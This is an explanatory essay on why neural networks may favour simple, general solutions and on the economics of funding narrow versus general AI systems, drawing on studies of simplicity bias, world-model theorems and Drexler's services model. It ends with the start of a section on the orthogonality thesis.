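Different parameter settings can make a network do exactly the same thing. For example, a network might have two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a third number and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If the two weights and the third number must each be −1 or 1, the network has eight settings.

There are 16 possible functions, because each of the four pairs of inputs can get a yes or a no. Three of the eight settings give no for every pair, and one gives yes for every pair. The other four settings give four different functions, which leaves ten functions that the network can't produce. The two constant functions are an eighth of the possible functions, but half of the settings produce them.

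Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a much stronger bias in larger networks. Their networks had seven on-off inputs, which have 128 combinations, so there were 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers drew random parameters 100 million times and measured each resulting function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress its list of outputs. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

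Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the networks with the strongest bias toward simple functions, the bias nearly cancelled this difference in numbers, so a random draw was about equally likely to give a function of any level of complexity.

The researchers weakened the bias towards simple functions by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that a network with random parameters usually computed one of them. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the correct function was simple. When it was very complex, both kinds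 did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fitted the training examples did no better than chance. Because the experiment varied the bias itself, it is good evidence that the bias helps networks generalise, at least on small problems of this kind.

### Whether training follows volume

Gradient training could still find rare functions and miss the common ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training the same network up to a million times, each time from new random parameters. In the main experiment, the network learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Training stopped once the network made no mistakes on 10,000 images, and the researchers then recorded its answers to 100 new images. There are about 10^30 possible lists of 100 answers.

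They then estimated how often each list would occur if they chose network parameters at random and kept only the networks that got every training image right. Such networks are too rare to find by random sampling, so they used an approximation that is exact for networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of lists made up 90 per cent of the probability under both, and their probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Trained networks got 1.9 per cent of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for the simulated random draws. More than half of all possible lists get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong. The researchers concluded that networks generalise mainly because of how parameters map to functions, and that the training method makes only a secondary difference.

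Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that an approximation requiring infinite width does not apply to practical networks. They drew real networks at random, kept those that fitted the training data, and found that these did worse on new data than trained networks. But this method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used another method with much more data and reached the opposite conclusion.

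Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied small networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations it has already visited often, so its estimates cover even very rare ones. Some runs took about three weeks. The accuracies below are for one of their networks on new images of handwritten digits.

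| Training images | Typical network that fits them all | Network from gradient training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The difference also shrank in most of the other networks, but it never disappeared. Gradient training therefore does more than pick a typical network that fits the data, especially when data is scarce. Volume might matter more for large language models, which train on vastly more data, but that extrapolates far beyond 600 images. Pakman and colleagues also say their networks are not meant to represent modern training.

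### The odds of drawing a trained network

Even if volume guides training, randomly chosen parameters are extraordinarily unlikely to produce a trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, calculated the odds for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They started from the trained model and moved its parameters in a random direction until its predictions had changed by more than a small fixed amount. They repeated this in many directions and used the distances to estimate the volume around the model in which networks behave almost identically.

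A few unusually long directions account for most of the volume. Random sampling nearly always misses them, so it gives an answer that is too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by using information that the training software already keeps to sample the directions likely to be long more often, and then correcting for this in the calculation.

They estimated that random initial parameters would produce such a network about once in 10^360,000,000 draws. That is about as likely as picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. In the units of the fixed-core example, the share is about 2^-1,200,000,000.

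The true probability may be much higher, because the method often gives only a lower bound. The figure also covers only networks that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, and nobody knows how many others predict text equally well. Still, Pythia 31M is much like the pond, because ordinary training routinely produces models of its quality.

Scherlis and Belrose also found that the region around the model tended to shrink as it learned during training, so training does not simply drift towards the largest regions. In another experiment, they trained an image network to do well on its training data but badly on other images, and the region around it was smaller than the one around a normal network. This fits the volume hypothesis, which holds that training reduces errors and that volume strongly influences which of the low-error networks it reaches. Scherlis and Belrose think a stricter version,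 in which training samples those networks exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false.

Small differences in width can have an enormous effect on volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that in a network with N parameters, a region twice as wide in every direction has 2^N times the volume. They add that many small regions could together have more volume than a large one, so the width of a single region doesn't determine which kind of network is most common.

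### How predicting the next word produces breadth

Simplicity favours general systems only if they are the simpler way to do well in training, which depends mostly on the data. A language model's objective is narrow. It only has to give a high probability to the next word, and its penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. But predicting the word after "the capital of Mongolia is" takes knowledge of geography, predicting the end of a sum takes arithmetic, and predicting an English sentence that follows its French original takes translation.

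Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic raises the probability the model gives to the right answer from 0.1 to 0.8. This saves 3 bits per answer, or 0.0003 bits per word on average. The gain is small compared with that from learning grammar, which affects every sentence. But it adds up to 300 million bits over a trillion words, so training still rewards learning arithmetic once the model has made the easier gains. Training rewards thousands of other skills in the same way.

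A reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns the general skill, because it could memorise the answers instead. The bias towards simplicity can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate procedure for each task takes 10,000 bits, while a general method takes a million bits plus 1,000 bits of detail for each task. The general method is then shorter in total if there are at least 112 tasks.

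| Tasks in the data | Separate procedures | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 1,001,000 bits |
| 100 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,100,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 2,000,000 bits |

With a single task, the narrow solution is far simpler. The general solution becomes simpler at 112 tasks, and at 1,000 it is shorter by 8 million bits. If each extra bit halves a solution's share of the parameter space, the general solution to 1,000 tasks takes up 2^8,000,000 times as much of that space as the narrow one. General systems could therefore be a negligible share of all networks and still be most of the networks that fit varied data. The calculation assumes that the tasks have enough in common for a general solution to save bits, and that the network is large enough to hold it.

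Training on one game does not favour breadth in this way. A network that plays only Go gets no reward for knowing geography or translating, and a procedure specific to Go is likely to be simpler than one that could also do those things. Even a language model's training objective produces a narrow system if the data is narrow. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, much as a language model predicts words. The network learned to represent the state of the board, but it could not have learned a language such as French from that data.

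A game with a rich enough world might reward many skills, so the variety of situations matters rather than whether they belong to a game. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) similarly argues that a model needs reasoning, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions and handle long inputs to predict accurately what a computer environment will show after an agent acts.

### Specialists around a general model

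Broad training also changes which designs are easy to reach next. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made a small random change to every parameter in language models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more often the altered version did better than the original on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

The changes rarely made a model better at everything. When the researchers tested 500 altered versions on seven tasks, the versions that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. They then made thousands of altered copies, kept the best 50 for a task and combined their answers by vote. In most tests, this method roughly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation. The method achieved almost nothing when applied to an untrained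 network.

These specialists presumably keep most of the original model's breadth, and some of their expertise was shallow. On a set of school mathematics problems, one group of 50 gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from getting more answers right.

A later test found weaker results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports making 300 random changes to each of 18 models, then testing each model's 20 best versions on new questions of the same kind. In 12 of the models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of them did. The new questions matter because picking the best of many random versions rewards luck as well as skill.

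Gan and Isola also tested the role of varied data by training simple networks to continue curves. One network saw several types, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves, and another saw only straight lines. They then tested 1,000 randomly changed copies of each network on a straight line. Small changes to the first network produced many kinds of curve, some of which fitted the line well. The second network already predicted the line almost perfectly, but its changed copies all did nearly the same thing. Changing an untrained network in this way produced no good solutions. The experiment is tiny, but it separates the effect of varied data from the effect of training itself.

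Evolution may produce something similar. Gan and Isola compare their result to the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours animals that can quickly learn what they need during their lives. The ability to learn flexibly would then give an animal a useful starting point for many specialised skills, just as a broadly trained model gives an engineer one.

### Whether general systems resemble one another

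If training on varied data keeps leading to the same kind of solution, general systems should have a lot in common. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. A representation is the pattern of numbers a network produces from an input such as a picture or a sentence. Pictures and text are both partial records of the same world, so networks trained on either might come to organise things in the same way. Huh and colleagues expect larger models, more varied data and more varied tasks to drive the convergence.

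*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a test of whether two models place the same items close together. For example, one can give 1,000 photographs to one model and their captions to the other, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If seven of the ten match, the overlap is 70 per cent. Unrelated models would overlap by about 1 per cent by chance.

Later work has questioned both the measurements and their interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better models are more alike only when researchers measure similarity by this overlap of neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested the hypothesis and proposed an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent convergence may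 come from chance correlations, which are more likely in larger models.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models organise meanings in similar ways but denies that they are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues define that reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper objects that representations can't converge to a distribution because it is not itself a representation. One could answer that they might converge on knowledge of the distribution, but the paper replies that Huh and colleagues don't say what that knowledge would consist of.

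At least some of the similarity may also have a more ordinary explanation. Large models learn from overlapping data that people produced, so they may share human ways of describing the world as well as facts about it. A network trained by another species with different senses would be a much harder test.

### The model inside a competent agent

A theorem gives firmer support for one kind of resemblance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to another state.

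The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state must depend only on the present state and the action, and must not change over time. The agent must see the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other. It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

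If the agent is good enough at such goals, its choices determine an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

- P is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.
- n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. It must be more than 1.
- δ is the failure rate. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

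The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose pressing a button sometimes lights a lamp. The agent will press the button 100 times, and can aim for the lamp to light either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A competent agent pursues whichever is more likely. If the agent switches goals when the cut-off is raised to about 70, the lamp must light on about 70 per cent of presses. The agent's behaviour therefore contains this information, whether or not anything inside the agent looks like a model.

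For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001 steps. With two steps the limit is about 0.75, which rules nothing out. For an event with a true probability of 0.001, the error at 101 steps can be nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent can be badly wrong about rare events.

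An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing such an agent whose behaviour is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The need for a model therefore comes from competence at goals with several steps. A narrow agent that pursues enough different long goals within one small environment would need a model of that environment too.

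Real agents fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed at some goals every time, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem also requires the agent to see the whole state, which is a more serious limit because no person or robot does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments the agent sees only partly.

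The theorem also limits how short a general agent's description can be. One fixed procedure extracts the model from any such agent, so the agent's description can't be much shorter than the model's. In a complicated world, this sets a minimum size for the core that all competent agents need. The minimum doesn't apply to a learner that has yet to learn about its environment, because it would fail too many goals at first to meet the theorem's conditions.

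Richens and colleagues suggest that the result could also explain how animals evolved such a wide range of mental abilities. An animal that may die if it takes the wrong route has to choose well the first time. This requires a model of its surroundings, and the same model can support planning and imagination. Simple navigation could therefore have been enough to produce these abilities, without the social life or uncertain food supply that other theories rely on. But this argument shows only that such a model would be useful. A species also has to be able to evolve one before selection can favour it.

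### What shared structure leaves open

Two agents with the same world model can want opposite things. An ambulance driver and a bank robber can use the same city map, and a chess program that can find the best move can also use its knowledge to lose on purpose. In the theorem, somebody gives the agent its goal as an input. A model of the lamp is equally useful for keeping it on and for keeping it off, so we can't tell from the model which an agent will do.

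The theorem also does not specify how an agent uses its model. One agent might plan by comparing possible futures, while another might have learned responses that contain the same information without planning at all. The theorem does not specify speed, memory or the arrangement of internal parts either, so two competent agents could still be far apart in the design space.

An agent can also do without some knowledge of causes. Suppose two dials in a factory always move together. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which one moves the other. Not knowing this doesn't affect which goals it can achieve while the factory stays the same, but it does if somebody disconnects one of the dials. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

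Two models with similar representations can still have different goals. Comparing which things each model represents as similar can show that both group dogs with wolves, for example, but not what either model will do when it meets a dog. Training may still make some goals more likely than others, perhaps because they are simpler or because they do better on the training data. Measuring how likely training is to reach each goal would require training many systems and comparing the goals they end up pursuing.

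## The cost and funding of narrow and general systems

A training process that can reach general designs will reach them only if someone pays for the training. The last part of claim B is that people will pay for narrow systems instead, because these are easier to build and fund.

Suppose a company is losing money to fraudulent card payments. It can give a developer a file of past payments, labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and hold some back to test the result. If the program costs $1 million and stops $3 million of fraud a year, it pays for itself in four months. A developer offering the company a system that can learn anything has no comparable test to offer, and the company has no use for most of what that system could do.

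### From general programs to useful ones

Nilsson (1995) recalls in *Eye on the Prize* that AI's early goal was to write programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. He describes a major shift from these to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one specialised area. A well-known example is R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out which parts each customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

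Funders pushed in the same direction. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Defense Department, then AI's main sponsor, from funding research with no direct relation to a military function. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end most of its support for AI. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), controversy over AI's social, ethical and philosophical implications also affected its funding and the objectives of many research programmes. In the mid-1980s, a panel of AI researchers debated whether funding agencies would still pay for pure research once companies were making money from AI.

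Twenty years later, supporters of general AI put more of the blame on researchers, arguing that the field had retreated to special, practical and manageable problems after unfounded hype and failed predictions. The two accounts are compatible, but they have different implications for claim B. General systems will always struggle for money if funders simply prefer useful programs. But if funding shifted because the general programs of the time didn't work, it could shift back once the technology improved.

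In 1995, Nilsson thought a second shift was beginning, back towards general programs, which would use specialised "performance programs" as tools, as people do. He was early, since GPT-3 only appeared in 2020, but current models do use calculators, search engines and other specialised software.

In 2005 Nilsson made an economic argument for general systems. Human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. Instead of building a special-purpose system for each task, he wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do. In a set of lecture slides, he placed an "employment test" beside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His list of jobs included receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Each job in such a test has an employer who already pays for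 it and can judge the work, which provides some of what general systems had lacked.

### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the narrow route its most developed form, a model called "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a task, such as translating a document or recognising an image, and developers keep adding services until they cover nearly everything people want done. AI research and development also consists of tasks, so some services help to build others.

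Suppose a port wants a program that reads customs forms. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, build and test a form reader, monitor it in use, and upgrade it when users complain. The form reader doesn't need to be able to learn anything else. Drexler separates competence at a task from the ability to learn it. People combine the two in one brain, but a company can keep them in different programs.

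By the definition used here, a collection of services that can add a wide enough range of new ones on request is a general system, even if every part of it is narrow. The model therefore supports claim B as a forecast about the parts, but it doesn't imply a world without general intelligence. Drexler didn't require every part to be narrow either, since the new services could be "both narrow and broad". He doubted that there would be demand for a single general agent, arguing that it would offer no compelling value over the services, which he also considered safer.

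### When one general system costs less

Suppose people want machines to do N tasks. They can build a narrow system for each one, or build one general system and adapt it N times. The two routes cost

N × c and F + N × a.

- c is the cost of building one narrow system.
- F is the cost of building the general system, which its developer pays once.
- a is the cost of adapting the general system to one task.

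Suppose a general system costs F to build and a to adapt to each task, while a narrow system costs c to build for each task. For N tasks, the general system is cheaper when N is greater than F / (c − a). If adapting the general system costs as much as building a narrow one, the general system is never cheaper.

A 2023 illustration, written as a criticism of the services model, sets F at $999 billion, a at $1 billion, and the cost of a narrow system at $1 trillion. The table compares this with a case in which a narrow system costs $2 billion. All the costs are hypothetical.

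| Cost of one narrow system | Tasks | Narrow route | General route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| $2 billion | 1 | $2 billion | $1 trillion |
| $2 billion | 867 | $1.734 trillion | $1.866 trillion |
| $2 billion | 999 | $1.998 trillion | $1.998 trillion |
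| $2 billion | 2,000 | $4 trillion | $2.999 trillion |

With the original figures, the two routes cost the same for one task, and the general route is cheaper for two or more. If narrow systems are cheap, the general route costs less only beyond 999 tasks. The United States government lists 867 detailed occupations, so at $2 billion each, a narrow system for every occupation would cost less than the general route. Dividing each occupation into 20 smaller tasks would not change this result if c and a both fell to a twentieth of their values.

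The original figures favour the general route because they assume that each narrow system costs a trillion dollars, which is exactly F + a, the cost of the general system plus one adaptation. The developer of a narrow system therefore saves nothing by leaving out the other tasks. Suppose instead that a narrow system needs only a fraction q of the general system's abilities and costs that fraction of F before adaptation. Then c = q × F + a, and the general route is cheaper when N is greater than 1/q. That threshold is 10 tasks if a typical task needs a tenth of the general system's abilities, and 1,000 if it needs a thousandth. The dispute about cost therefore depends largely on how much different tasks have in common, as does the dispute about performance.

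Drexler's services would also change the calculation by lowering c. If software can design, build and test a form reader, each new narrow system might cost very little. But someone has to pay for the development services first. The services route then costs a fixed sum plus a small amount for each task, as the general route does, so neither has an automatic advantage.

### Risk, delay and the cost of each use

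The formula assumes that the general project succeeds. If each attempt costs F and has a one in ten chance of working, the expected spending to reach the first success is 10 × F. This raises the break-even point from 1 task to 10 with the expensive narrow systems, and from 999 to 9,990 with the cheap ones. In 1980 nobody could have said that a general system was likely to succeed, whatever the budget, so a funder who chose programs like R1 may have made the right decision given what was known.

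Delay also reduces the value of a return. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $1 million that arrives in five years is worth about $620,000 today. The fraud detector starts earning money within months, while a general system may need years of research before it earns anything.

Most buyers, however, don't have to pay all of F, so the general route can be cheaper even for a small company that would never fund a general model. If a developer spends $1 billion on a general model and splits the cost among 10,000 customers, each pays $100,000. A customer who can adapt the model for another $100,000 saves $1.8 million compared with building a narrow system for $2 million, even if they have only one task. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so the customer pays only to adapt and run them.

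Narrow systems cost less to run. If the general model is free to obtain, the narrow detector costs $1.9 million more upfront than an adapted general model. But if the general model costs a tenth of a cent more for each payment it checks, the extra running costs cancel that difference after 1.9 billion payments, which a large card network handles within a week. For a lawyer who drafts ten contracts a day, the extra cost per use hardly matters.

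Computer chips have moved between specialised and general designs. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to design a set of custom chips for its calculators. Intel proposed a more general chip that software could adapt to the job, and this became the first commercial microprocessor. General chips went on to replace many custom circuits, but bitcoin miners later switched from general processors to chips that can only mine. Mining repeats one calculation so often that a small saving each time pays for the design of a separate chip.

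A company can also start with the general model and shrink it, as Michaud and colleagues did in their pruning experiments. This makes adaptation more expensive but lowers the cost of each use. How far to shrink the model depends on the job. Translation probably needs much less of the model's ability than running a company does, so a translation model can be shrunk further.

### Tasks that do not come apart

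Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, set out his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). One is that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on broad background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass the impression to another service that wrote the post.

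Ngo accepted that a general system could have parts, but denied that people should have to specify or even understand them. Systems trained as a whole were already beating designs that people had divided up by hand, because people don't know the best internal divisions. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes a similar forecast from Rohin Shah, another AI researcher. Shah expected services to come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it.

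Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient, especially if that system can pick up a new task without retraining. This is the case where q is large in the cost formula. But separate services can also share a faculty. A hundred of them could call on one language service that only has to be built once. The argument for merging then depends on how much gets lost or delayed when the services pass work to each other.

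Connections between services can be expensive to build and maintain. If every pair of services needs its own connection, 10 services need 45 connections and 100 services need 4,950. A common format reduces this to one connection per service. Ordinary language now provides such a format, because one model can describe a problem in words and another can read the description. This makes Drexler's collection of services easier to assemble than it was in 2019, though words may still lose some of the overall impression that Ngo had in mind.

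### How lumpy tasks and innovations are

The economist Robin Hanson defended the services model in *How Lumpy AI Services?* by comparing AI systems to companies. He asked how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how many of them one system has to handle together for the work to be efficient. Economists have long studied the same question about companies, which they call "make or buy". A carmaker may design its own engines, because they have to suit the rest of the car, but buy tyres from a supplier with a simple contract. According to Hanson, companies tend to do better by keeping an activity in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when a useful contract for it is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller companies tend to be more efficient.

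Hanson thinks people who expect one large AI system to do everything are repeating the mistake Marx and Engels made when they expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. He also thinks these people overestimate how easy it is to build large software without internal structure. He wrote that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and he expected larger systems to need much more.

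The comparison is useful, but it doesn't always favour small systems. Training a leading general model has a very high fixed cost, which is a standard reason for an industry to have few suppliers. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing, whereas a company that doubles its work usually has to hire more people. An economy could therefore have a handful of suppliers of general models and thousands of companies that turn them into specific products, much as a few chip makers supply manufacturers of all sorts of devices.

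Innovation can also be lumpy, meaning that a single advance makes a system much better at many things at once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson said he thought this was rare. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen mostly in small steps since about 1800. Research citations show a similar pattern, since the most cited papers in every field receive a fairly small share of the total. He expected AI to advance in the same way. He also argued that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general.

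If that is right, each small advance lowers the cost of a few tasks, and narrow systems spread gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. The 2023 illustration instead implies that machines can do almost none of the tasks until the first trillion dollars is spent, and almost all of them soon afterwards.

The development of language models doesn't fit either picture well. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each more general than the one before, and people could use each of them while OpenAI worked on the next. The ability grew in steps, but each step improved many tasks at once. This made general systems easier to fund, because they now brought early returns, which had once been an advantage of narrow systems. An investor didn't have to pay all of F before seeing a result, since every model was a test of the approach and the later ones had paying customers.

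The smartphone is a counterexample to Hanson's claim about tools. It replaced many people's cameras, maps, alarm clocks and music players because these functions could share one screen, battery and processor. But professional photographers still buy cameras, so the example supports his view at the top of the market.

### What foundation models changed

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, and it didn't discuss foundation models. Many readers understood it to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. This approach was reasonable while training was cheap, but it becomes very wasteful when every model must learn the same language and facts about the world at great expense. A foundation model lets developers pay for that learning once.

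In 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that they had weakened one of his arguments against general agents, that combining so many functions in a single system would make it too complex. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them.

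But he kept the model. Developers still fine-tune general models, training them a little further on a particular task, or give them instructions that restrict them to a role. He took this as evidence that general ability makes specialisation easier. He still saw no persuasive case that a single powerful agent would be more valuable, and he expected the best general applications to combine several models, even for language tasks.

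His revised view fits the evidence better, but it supports claim B much less than the original did. In the original, people could fund narrow systems one at a time and combine them to reach general ability, whereas in the revised version many of the narrow services depend on a general model that someone has already funded.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives an example of how a developer that builds a separate specialised system can lose its lead to a general one. The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, mainly on its own financial material. The model was more accurate than GPT-3 on financial tasks but worse outside finance. OpenAI's GPT-4 then beat it on specialised financial tasks while remaining good at a wide range of others. OpenAI's specialised programming system lost its lead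 in the same way.

Hasan and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β.

- A is accuracy and G is generality.
- S is simplicity, which is lower for systems with more hidden technical and organisational complexity.
- α and β are positive numbers that set the shape of the trade-off.

Suppose α is 2 and β is 1, so that A² + G² = 1 − S. At a simplicity of 0.5, a specialist with a generality of 0.2 can reach an accuracy of about 0.68, while a system with a generality of 0.5 reaches only 0.5. If the more general system's simplicity falls to 0.1, its accuracy rises to about 0.81, and it beats the specialist in both accuracy and generality. This is how they explain GPT-4, which used more parameters, more varied data and more computing power. They didn't fit the formula to measurements, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. Like the earlier calculation with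 transfer, it allows a generalist with a bigger budget to beat a specialist.

### The bill for adaptation

Some of the complexity ends up with the customer. Hasan and colleagues describe Debrief, a tool that the bank Morgan Stanley gives to its financial advisers. About 40 seconds after a client meeting, the adviser has a summary, a draft email and updated records, work that used to take half an hour. To support the tool, the bank has data systems that meet the regulators' rules, procedures for managing the model's risks, and a group of specialists who oversee the arrangement.

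These costs are part of *a*, so *a* is larger than the price of a little extra training. But a bank that built a narrow system for the same job would also have to protect its clients' data and answer to its regulators. Costs that are the same for both systems cancel out in *c* − *a*, so they don't affect the break-even point. Only costs peculiar to general models raise the break-even point, such as checking for mistakes across a much wider range of possible answers.

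Narrow systems also have hidden costs. Before large language models, a team that wanted to predict which customers would leave had to study how those customers behaved, decide which patterns to measure and prepare the data by hand. The developers often had to work closely with the department that would use the result. Much of that work was specific to one problem, so the organisation had to pay for it again on the next project.

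The number of tasks isn't fixed either. Hasan and colleagues expect cheaper general-purpose thinking to have the usual effects of a cheaper input, including new uses that weren't worth the cost before. They cite the payments company Klarna, which used AI tools to cut the time for a marketing campaign from six weeks to seven days and to make its marketing more personal. A fall in *a* can therefore help the general route both by increasing the saving on each task and by adding tasks that nobody would have paid a specialist developer to automate.

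### What investors fund and what customers buy

The prediction that nobody would fund general systems was wrong. Developers of the leading general models now take in billions of dollars a year, and investors have funded much larger spending on chips and data centres. Usage has grown quickly too. According to a figure cited by Hasan and colleagues, 43 per cent of workers in the United States were using tools like ChatGPT by April 2025. The investment shows that investors expect general models to be profitable, but it doesn't show that the models have already paid for themselves.

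It is hard to tell from a developer's accounts whether customers prefer narrow products. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for software that drafts contracts, and the software company pays $30 of that to the developer of the general model inside it. Someone measuring the market for specialised products would count $100, and someone measuring the revenue of general models would count $30. Both figures are correct, but adding them would count the $30 twice. The developer's revenue also includes subscriptions from people who buy a general system because they want one assistant for everything.

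Klarna's customer-service assistant belongs to the first kind of sale. By the company's own figures, it handled 2.3 million chats in one month in early 2024, equivalent to the work of 700 agents, and Klarna projected that it would add $40 million in profit. The assistant does a narrow job, but that doesn't make it a narrow system. A general model told to discuss only refunds and payments can still do everything else as soon as somebody removes the instruction. Heavy further training or pruning might make it narrow in the strict sense.

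Products of this kind support claim B if it is about what customers buy, but count against it if it is about which designs perform the task. Their makers get the commercial advantages of a defined task, with a clear test and a known buyer, while relying on a system that someone else funded because of its breadth.

Many strictly narrow systems remain in use. Hasan and colleagues mention models that predict credit risk, detect fraud or identify customers who are likely to leave. These often outperform human judgement at their one task and can't do anything else. They suit work that repeats the same decision on well-organised data, and they are usually cheap to run. Narrow systems probably outnumber general ones among those deployed, much as insect species with narrow diets outnumber those with broad ones, but we can infer little from this about where most of the money goes.

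General models may increase the number of narrow systems. Besides writing a chess engine for its own use, a general model could write a fraud detector for a customer, who could then run that small program without paying for the general model each time. This is close to Drexler's service for developing new services, except that a single broad system does much of the development. As narrow systems become cheaper to build this way, people will want more of them, which will also increase the need for the general system that builds them.

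## What the answer means for AI safety

Writers on AI safety draw on both claims. Some argue that because possible minds vary widely, nobody can infer an AI's goals from its intelligence. Others argue that a single powerful general agent is less of a danger if narrow systems dominate anyway, or that people should build only narrow systems.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from the premise that human minds form a tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look almost the same side by side, however different the two people seem to us. An AI's mind could be much further from ours, and its only final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

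Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The exceptions include very simple minds, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and intelligent minds that want to be stupid and can change themselves, which may not stay intelligent for long.

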